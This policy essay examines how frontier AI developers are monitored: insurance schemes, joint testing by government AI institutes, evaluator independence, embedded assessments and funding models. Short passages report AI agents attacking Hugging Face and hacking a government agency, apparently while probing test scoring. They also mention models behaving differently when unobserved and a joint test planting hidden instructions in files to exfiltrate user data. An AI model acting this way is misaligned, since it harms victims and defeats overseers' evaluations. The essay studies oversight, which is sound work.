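Owners of a dangerous technology have sometimes voluntarily paid for a shared monitor. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, Germany, killing one person and injuring several. A competent inspector could have found the fault, but regular inspections were not yet common. Koivula and Tlaie recount how more than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure their boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the German inspection bodies that now check products such as cars and medical devices.

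The association fits Diamond's model well. One inspector could serve all the members, so none of them had to employ an expert for a few days' work a year. Boilers mostly failed independently, from causes such as corrosion. Members also had little reason to free-ride, because a report on one boiler was of no use to the owner of another, and an owner who skipped inspection could lose his building. German states later excused members' boilers from official inspections, which gave non-members another reason to join.

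Frontier AI has few of these advantages. There are only a handful of developers, and if their systems share a weakness, those systems may fail together. More importantly, a brewer whose boiler exploded lost his own brewery, while most of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who have never dealt with its developer.

### Monitors who would pay for the harm

Insurance can move some of that harm back onto someone who can prevent it. If the law makes developers liable and an insurer covers the damages, the insurer loses money whenever it fails to notice a danger. It therefore has a reason to monitor even if nobody else contributes, and to be honest with itself about the results. This is close to Diamond's answer to the problem of trusting the bank, which also penalizes the monitor for its failures.

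Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that insurers with such an incentive can charge careless companies more, inspect them, make cover conditional on safety practices, refuse to cover them, and pay for safety research. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a developer that doesn't have to pay for an accident has less reason to avoid one. Insurance makes the world safer only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Critics have documented insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to meet requirements only on paper and hide information.

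Trout thinks insurance is most useful for rare catastrophes that hurt people who aren't customers. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid smaller failures that annoy their users. For frontier AI, he favours a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a single specialised mutual, which is an insurer they own together. The law would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through their own insurance subsidiaries. A single insurer would pay K once per developer and would have no rivals to free-ride on its safety research. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the idea, although the company did not fund the research.

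An insurer also can't pay more than it has, so one with $1 billion has no more reason to prevent a $100 billion accident than a $1 billion one. The related risks that make it hard to judge a monitor's record are dangerous for an insurer too, because a flaw that several developers share could produce all its claims at once. For this reason, Koivula and Tlaie expect the global and systemic nature of AI risks to make insurance difficult, and they want stronger liability laws to support it.

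An insurer also has no particular reason to tell the public what it finds. Knowing which developer is careless is worth money as long as competitors don't know it too, and the insurer's clients would probably insist on confidentiality. A mutual could therefore make developers more careful while voters and legislators learned nothing except, perhaps, what the developers pay in premiums.

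## What have shared monitoring efforts in AI produced, and at what cost?

Governments, evaluators and campaigners already share some of the work of monitoring frontier developers. They jointly summarise the evidence and test models, share software and sign the same demands. Much of their contribution is the time of staff who would be paid anyway, so the total cost is hard to calculate. The amount of repeated work they avoid is easier to see. Only a few of these efforts have given the public information about a developer that the developer had not published itself.

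### One summary for 29 countries

The International AI Safety Report summarises what researchers know about general-purpose AI's abilities, its risks and possible safeguards. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, asked for it. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), drew on contributions from more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

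Most of those 32 bodies would probably have had no report of this size if they had needed to commission their own. If all of them had commissioned one, they would have needed 3,200 contributors, or the same hundred people would have had to write it 32 times. Britain does much of the organising. Its government commissioned the report and the AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to a press release from the International AI Safety Report. Britain has kept paying even though other countries can read the report whether or not they help.

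A hundred authors and 32 nominating bodies could easily have hindered each other, so the governments gave the experts full discretion over the content. By contrast, government delegates approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line.

Even so, a yearly report was too slow. The first edition came out in January 2025, and an interim update followed in October because the field had changed so much, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. A second update, on safeguards and risk management, came out in November (Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), *International AI Safety Report 2025*), and the next full edition in February 2026. Each update gets the evidence to policymakers sooner but takes more of the experts' time.

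The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does similar work for all UN members. It has a wider remit than the International AI Safety Report, but Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's preliminary report of 1 July 2026 covered seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel also said that governments that wait for firm evidence about AI may miss their chance to prevent harm, a problem for anyone who summarises that evidence.

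In September, about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the panel published a second report, about AI agents and loss of human control. It relied heavily on that attack. OpenAI and METR had already described the attack in public, so the panel mainly brought it to governments' attention and explained what it meant. Even a public explanation doesn't always reach readers. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* still described the attack as a search for test answers, almost a month after METR reported that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

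### Nine institutes test two agents

Unlike a summary, joint testing can produce new evidence. Government AI institutes formed an international network in 2024, and the AI Security Institute lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In late 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and made the UK its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

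The network has published three joint tests. The first was a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). In the third, published in July 2025, every member except the United States tested AI agents.

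*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the third test worked. Singapore led one half, in which two agents received 158 tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests in which a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data to a stranger. The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight languages, and Singapore ran them. Two other models then judged the agents' actions, and human annotators checked the judgments.

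Any of the institutes could have run the English tasks alone, but sharing the work meant that no institute had to find qualified speakers of all nine languages. Those speakers also made one of the most useful discoveries, which was that the judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that relied on automatic scoring in those languages could therefore get a false picture of how safe an agent is.

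Agreeing on the details took work that a single tester could have avoided. For example, an agent that sends a patient's details to a doctor without anonymising them passes or fails depending on whether the testers consider the request harmless, so all nine institutes had to agree on that. They also had to decide which parts of the code to translate. Their first instructions to the judge models listed only ways to fail, and the judges sometimes marked a success as a failure until the institutes rewrote the instructions.

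The UK led the other half of the exercise, which helps in estimating costs. With the EU and Australia, it gave two openly available models 119 hacking puzzles, normally allowing ten attempts at each. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. One model's basic run could therefore use at most about 3 billion tokens, which would cost about $3,000 at a hypothetical price of $1 per million. If each of the 70 listed contributors spent two weeks on the exercise, that would equal about three years of work for one person, so staff time probably cost far more than computing.

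### Why testers can disagree about the same model

The three institutes in the hacking tests first ran the same baseline to make sure their set-ups were consistent. They then varied one thing at a time. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, significantly reduced the number of puzzles one model solved but did not change the other model's success rate. Two institutes that used different temperatures could therefore get different results for the first model even if neither made a mistake. Rewording the agents' instructions or removing one of their tools made no significant difference.

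The institutes also learned how large a token allowance was worth paying for. Doubling it to 5 million tokens hardly helped, and for both models most of the benefit came before 1 million. The original allowance had looked too small because one model, which the exercise calls Model E, had used it up in 81 percent of its failures on the harder set of puzzles. Anyone testing similar models can now save the money a larger allowance would cost, although more capable models may make better use of long attempts.

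When testers don't coordinate, their results can differ by much more than this. In 2023 Hugging Face reported that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 64 percent on one implementation of MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, and 49 percent on another. The two implementations presented the questions and scored the answers differently. A buyer who saw only one score could have misjudged the model.

The public has learned little about developers from the network's tests. The third exercise focused more on testing methods than on scores, and it labels its models A to F, so a voter can't learn from it which company's agent commits fraud more readily. The network also appears to have stopped running joint exercises, at least in public. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found none after July 2025, which was before any of the agents in the 2026 incidents had attacked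 anyone. By contrast, the British institute, working alone, published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos within six days.

### Who learns to run the tests

Adan and colleagues recorded what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led them also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the agent test, Australia, France, South Korea and the EU ran models as well. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, translated and annotated the Kiswahili material, and helped analyse the hacking results, but there is no record of it running a model in any exercise. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national income alone doesn't explain which institutes ran models.

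Under Galeotti and Goyal's model, this would seem efficient, since a few specialists can run the tests for everybody. Adan and colleagues object that if Kenya can't rerun the test itself, it depends on other countries to decide what counts as harm and to repeat the test when a new model comes out. In the agent test, the scoring tools worked badly in Kiswahili, and the institutes that best understood the language, or could have, had the least control over those tools. The eight translated languages included Hindi and Telugu, but no Indian institute belongs to the network.

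The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role, or whether giving them one would have made the judges more accurate. But they do show a drawback of delegation that Diamond's formula leaves out. Members who delegate the work may lose the ability to do it, and therefore to notice when the agent has done it badly. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test. This would duplicate more work and probably slow the exercises.

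### Britain loses early access and gets it back

A government can test a model before release only if the developer provides it, and another government may object to the developer doing so. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, it gave access only to American organisations. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the British safety testing institute out of its pre-release testing.

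Later that month, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain their newest models until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Yet the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy had exceptions or the US government had already finished testing the model.

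On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the US government had dropped its request that AI developers not share models. Neither the White House nor the two companies had confirmed this when Reuters published *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

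The American request had a plausible security reason, because a model that is good at finding software flaws may find them in American systems too. If the US had shared its results, the request could even have saved work, because British testers could have concentrated on what the Americans had missed. If the results stayed secret, British testers would have had to repeat the work later or go without it. Americans would also have lost out, because they benefit from what Britain's better-funded institute publishes. More British funding would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, so a coalition takes a risk if its members assume that one well-funded tester will always be able to test for them.

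### Software, scores and incident reports

Testing software is easier to share than access to AI models. In 2024 the British institute released Inspect, a free program for building and running tests of AI models. It saves evaluators from writing their own code to send questions to a model, let an agent use tools, score answers and keep a record. British taxpayers paid for it, and evaluators anywhere, including those at AI companies, can use and improve it.

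In the third joint exercise, Inspect gave the institutes a common way to describe messages and an agent's use of tools. For the harder hacking puzzles, they used a version that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published online. Because the software was public, they could use it even though the United States did not take part in the exercise.

Groups that use free software still need money for the computers that run the models. IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, relied on computing from five short-term sources, each of which required a separate application. The sums can be small. A Sunbird AI project in Uganda needed about 20 hours on advanced chips, which a foundation grant covered. But a grant for one study doesn't pay to repeat it when developers release new models, and none of the five African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues examined had secured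 computing beyond the project itself.

Shared collections of results could save even more work, because a group that finds a reliable score doesn't need to run the test itself. The EvalEval Coalition, a network of researchers who study AI evaluation, collects results in a common format. As the case of LLaMA 65B shows, the format matters because comparing two scores is of little use without a record of how each tester got them. Contributors have a reason to skip these details, because entering them takes work and mostly benefits other people.

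The AI Incident Database and a similar monitor at the OECD both work mainly from news reports, so they make public incidents easier to find and compare but seldom uncover new ones. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister told the UN that an OpenAI agent had hacked into an Australian government agency in June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. A database that relies on the press could easily have missed such an incident for those three months.

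Developers can tell each other about such problems sooner. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about their models' weaknesses and dangerous capabilities, and about threats to those models. The forum has tried this with Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, reports that the first year led to concrete improvements in safety, but gives no examples that an outsider could check.

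This sharing is a club good, and the members want it to stay partly closed. The forum warns that companies will share less if sharing obliges them to report to a regulator. That is probably true, so an arrangement that makes AI safer can leave the public no better informed. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies best known for cooperating with evaluators, have found it hard to go further. The Center for AI Safety cites a report that they nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

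### Four days to test Astra

Evaluators have begun to share rules about their own working conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for an independent test. These cover the evaluator's access to the model, resources, freedom to analyse the results and openness about methods. Evaluators that adopt the standard answer questions about how the test went and their conflicts of interest.

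SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, but that it got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Under AEF-1, at least 20 business days are often necessary, so SecureBio had cut the scope of its assessment. Without this disclosure, readers told only that an outside group had tested Astra for biological risks might have assumed the testing was much more thorough.

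Answering a questionnaire takes little time compared with testing a model, so AEF-1 may reveal the most of these efforts for the work involved. Because the questions are the same for everyone, readers could also compare several evaluators' answers to see which developers allow enough time.

Disclosure hasn't yet given evaluators more time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that developers often give outside groups only 10 to 14 days' notice, and he expected this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the companies can almost dictate the terms. Evaluators might do better if they all refused deadlines shorter than 20 days, but each would be tempted to accept one, because a developer needs only one evaluator to agree to be able to say it had outside testing.

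### What a signature is worth

Signing a joint statement takes almost no effort, so groups have little reason to free-ride on each other's signatures. In 2025, more than 30 organisations and experts, including Transparency International and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, backed a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, the rules for employees who report wrongdoing. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit, organised the campaign, which also saved its supporters from writing separately to each company.

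The campaign was easy to agree on because it first asked companies only to publish their whistleblowing policies, which most of them presumably already had. Later they were to show how well the policies worked. wallstreet-online's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* states that OpenAI was the only frontier developer that had published its policy at the time. OpenAI had done so before the campaign started, after journalists revealed its restrictive exit agreements. If other companies published theirs afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether the campaign had persuaded them, since California passed protections for AI whistleblowers that September.

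Signing can harm signatories later if a company retaliates. By October 2025, NBC News had found that OpenAI had subpoenaed more non-profits than previously known, including the San Francisco Foundation. Signing alongside many others may therefore offer less protection than Cashman's model assumes.

Governments have made larger demands. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which 22 political leaders endorsed. They want mandatory tests before release, independent evaluators with enough access, common standards and a system for sharing reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider a new international institution. The call is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it (Hindustan Times, 2026). Most of the best-known developers are therefore based in countries that did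 not sign. However, the president of the European Commission did, and the EU can already demand information from companies that sell there.

Some of the absent countries have made their own plans. Britain intends to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a single set of principles and standards for frontier AI, according to LBC. In September, China and the United States set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. In October, a new American task force told developers that they must report security incidents with their models, according to Reuters. Unless these governments share what they receive, a country outside these arrangements will still learn of many incidents late, and several regulators may investigate the same one.

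### Allies who want different things

Coalitions that negotiate over laws are harder to hold together than coalitions that sign a short request. In October 2025, groups worried about catastrophic AI risks argued about whether to leave a broader alliance that included child safety and labor campaigners. Senator Ted Cruz and the AI industry wanted Congress to override state AI laws. The writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht proposed that the catastrophic-risk groups accept the override in return for federal rules on frontier AI, even if it meant abandoning their allies.

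Leicht reasoned that the safety groups, being small, would do better to settle early, before their issue lost attention. As more people noticed AI, he expected concerns about children and jobs to crowd out concerns about frontier models, and industry money to strengthen the groups' opponents.

Shakeel Hashim disagreed in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. He thought the threat from industry money was exaggerated, because there was little evidence that a similar campaign by cryptocurrency companies had decided elections. He also doubted that the deal could pass. A plan to suspend state laws had failed to get even 50 votes in the Senate, and a new one would probably need 60. Democrats would insist on exceptions, and each exception would lose Republican votes. Even if the deal passed, the safety groups would be known for betraying their partners and would struggle to find allies for their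 next campaign. He suggested a narrower deal in which federal rules on frontier safety would replace only the state laws on that subject.

Events since then count somewhat against Leicht's forecast. Data centres and jobs did become prominent, but so did frontier risks after the attack on Hugging Face, and the call by 22 leaders was entirely about frontier models. Hashim's prediction about betrayal is harder to test because no betrayal has occurred.

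The dispute was about laws, and groups that disagree about laws can still pay for monitoring together. A child-safety charity and a group worried about human extinction may want opposite deals in Congress, yet both could use a reliable test of whether a chatbot manipulates people. They would be more likely to disagree about which test to fund next, so an agreement to fund one test at a time may last longer than a permanent alliance with a shared budget.

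## Who checks the monitors, and who should pay them?

When groups pay for one shared test and the tester overlooks a danger, none of them will hear about it. They may also stop looking for dangers themselves, and the tester may grow too close to the companies it tests. In Diamond's formula for delegated monitoring, the cost of preventing these problems is part of D, the cost of keeping the monitor honest. D depends on who chooses the monitor, who pays it and whether anyone re-checks its work. In AI, developers still decide most of this.

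### One mistake, many readers

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave outsiders their only independent look at OpenAI's internal records, so journalists, legislators and researchers all had to rely on it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the investigators, later wrote that the output of the AI agents the team relied on was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Any errors the investigators missed would have misled everyone who read the report.

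A second monitor adds little protection if it uses the same method as the first. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers can no longer reliably evaluate how they behave when they think nobody is watching. Repeating the same test would not reveal that behavior, but an evaluator who studies the model's training records or internal workings has a better chance of noticing it.

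### When advice leaves a group worse informed

*Proxy Advisory Firms* (Andrey Malenko and Nadya Malenko, 2019) models companies that sell investors recommendations on how to vote at shareholder meetings. Each shareholder can research a proposal herself, buy the adviser's recommendation, or vote without information. Mistakes by shareholders who do their own research are independent and mostly cancel out, as they do among Martinelli's voters, but everyone who buys the recommendation shares its mistakes.

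Suppose that 11 shareholders vote on a proposal. Research makes a shareholder right 70 percent of the time, while the adviser is right either 80 or 95 percent of the time. The majority then chooses correctly this often:

| Shareholders who follow the adviser | Adviser right 80% of the time | Adviser right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None (all do research) | 92% | 92% |
| Four | 86% | 96% |
| All | 80% | 95% |

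The group does worse with the weaker adviser than with none, even though the adviser is more accurate than any single shareholder. Shareholders may still buy the advice because it costs less than research. Each compares what she saves with her own share of the harm from a worse decision, and ignores the harm to the other ten. If four shareholders follow the adviser, it has to be right about 89 percent of the time for the group to do as well as it would without one.

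Malenko and Malenko likewise find that, in general, an adviser makes votes better informed only if its information is precise enough. But a very accurate adviser can charge so much that too few shareholders buy its advice. Regulators can't necessarily fix this by reducing the adviser's market power, since that can draw more shareholders away from doing their own research.

Published reports on AI developers are free to read, which makes it even more tempting to rely on them. But a report can only replace research that somebody would otherwise have done. Few charities would have run a $250,000 test, so a mediocre shared test leaves them better informed, provided they know it is mediocre. Reports are more likely to replace cheaper work. A journalist who can quote a well-known index's grades may never open the safety documents behind them, and a foundation may see no need to fund a second evaluator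 at a company where METR already works.

### Money and access

Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron and also earned millions in consulting fees from it. The auditor ignored signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Koivula and Tlaie cite this as a warning against letting AI companies pay their own evaluators. They add that an evaluator's staff may own shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope to work for one later.

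In September 2026, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. They come from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic pays for their work directly. Accenture has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote business use of Anthropic's AI, so a harsh assessment could endanger more than one contract. According to CNBC, Anthropic said that it was paying because the work was urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

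Even METR, which takes no money from AI companies, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

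Some of these ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths with the companies during their careers. A developer can also benefit from an evaluator's caution without threatening anyone, because every evaluator knows the developer could invite somebody else next time.

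### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects their honesty comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with the regulator and 473 plants.

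About half of the plants, selected at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several rules at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one.
- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, which did not depend on keeping the plant happy.
- Engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
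- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, tiny particles that damage the lungs. The true figure was 59 percent. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report that a plant complied when it didn't.

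Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The heaviest polluters made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator could impose severe penalties, including closure.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported honestly where the new rules applied and kept understating pollution where they didn't, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. But the experiment tested the rules as a package, so it doesn't show how much the lottery would have achieved without the re-checks or the pool. Gujarat's regulator made random assignment part of its official rules in 2015.

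AI evaluators have a harder job than the engineers who measured chimney emissions. A chimney has a true emission level, so measuring it twice should give similar results. To re-check a test of an AI model, a second team needs the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same tools, and the developer may be the only one who can provide them.

### What developers promised

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman replied that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduces both posts.

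On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, assign an internal team to check these controls, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee this work. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, including the statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

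The accord is voluntary and leaves out most of the changes made in Gujarat. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single way of testing. Each company can choose its own evaluator and negotiate the terms. The evaluator's reports go to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four steps requires anyone to publish them or check them again.

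A few governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, endorsed a similar declaration in Paris in November. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the declaration.

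### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator learns a lot from conversations with staff. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual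 property, which he denied. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes a letter in which the three researchers warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly.

OpenAI disputed this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied that the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

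Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and generally keeps employment matters private. If the researchers did leak secrets, any company would have had reason to act. But OpenAI has not explained publicly what they were not allowed to share, so a colleague who wants to help an evaluator may decide it is safest to say nothing. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

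### What OpenAI's assessors can see

That agreement was part of a pilot with four organisations, which OpenAI announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ considerably:

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
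| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and how well OpenAI monitors its models | Narrower than METR had proposed, but METR sets its own priorities within the run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

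The four use different methods, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake. But Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

Apollo Research has published unusually clear terms for its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't ask it to remove a finding for being unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers will at least know that some evidence is missing. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)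 calls the right to explain the conditions of its work an essential part of the agreement.

Critics said this was not the access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mother Jones was among the harshest critics, though it disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the access fell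 short of Altman's pledge.

### A standards body run by developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning an organisation provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that SAFA is modelled on the US regulator for brokers and investment firms. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not appear to have launched it by the end of November.

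SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should also test models itself, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report. The possible scientific advisers included METR's head, Beth Barnes, although the planners had not yet approached everyone on their list.

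A shared body could stop developers from playing evaluators off against each other. If SAFA accredited only auditors who insisted on 20 business days for a test, no member could get the work done in four by threatening to hire someone else. But a shared body could also make the monitors' problems worse, because developers would influence who qualifies as an auditor, and a flaw in SAFA's standards would affect tests at every member company.

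The comparison with brokers is also misleading. American brokers generally have to join their regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, and pay it fees. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises that regulator, but SAFA would have no such supervisor. The planners did not expect Meta to join the first round of assessments, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks each company should be responsible for its own products.

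### The case for letting developers choose

Developers have reasonable arguments for selecting their own evaluators. An evaluator who examines an unreleased model may see how to break its safeguards, so one careless organisation could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Expertise is also scarce. Only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, and someone who can test a model's knowledge of viruses may be unable to test its hacking skills. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's work with outside organisations that have deep expertise in particular risks. A public body may also need months to appoint an evaluator, while developers release new models every few weeks.

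These are good reasons to exclude unqualified evaluators, but not to let developers choose freely among qualified ones. An independent fund could vet evaluators' security and skills in advance, then draw lots among those that pass. Even if only three groups can test for biological risks, the developer would not know which one it would get. Commercial arbitration offers a compromise, in which each side can strike a few names from a list but can't pick the arbitrator alone.

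The argument about speed is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI took just over nine weeks after Altman's pledge to sign agreements with evaluators it chose itself. An evaluator appointed for a year, before anyone knows which models the company will release, could start sooner than one who has to negotiate each time.

### Four ways to pay

Who pays affects both free-riding and independence, and none of the options avoids every problem.

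| Who pays | Who can free-ride | Main threat to independence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, for an evaluator it chooses | Readers, but the developer pays anyway | The evaluator wants the next contract | Anthropic and Accenture |
| Donors | Other donors, governments and developers | The evaluator still needs the developer's permission | METR |
| Taxpayers | Other countries | Politicians can cut the budget or object to a critical report | Britain's AI Security Institute |
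| All developers, through an independent fund | Developers that refuse to join, unless the law compels them | Developers may influence the fund's rules | None yet for frontier AI |

The fourth option is Koivula and Tlaie's common fund, which would take a small share of AI companies' capital spending and could also accept donations. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, would bring the first members together and provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. An independent non-profit would then run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid breaking competition law.

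The fund, rather than the companies, would select and pay the evaluators. To qualify, an evaluator would need strong security and a record of finding flaws in AI systems. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. After a set period, an evaluator would have to switch to evaluating a different company. Rotation limits cosy relationships but wastes experience, because the evaluator has to learn how another developer's systems work.

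This plan includes the central pool that Gujarat used, but not the lottery, and it mentions a second reviewer rather than systematic re-checks. The fund could afford both the lottery and the re-checks. Even if it repeated one test in five at full price, the smallest contribution Koivula and Tlaie expect from a company would pay for about 20 different tests at $400,000 each, instead of 25.

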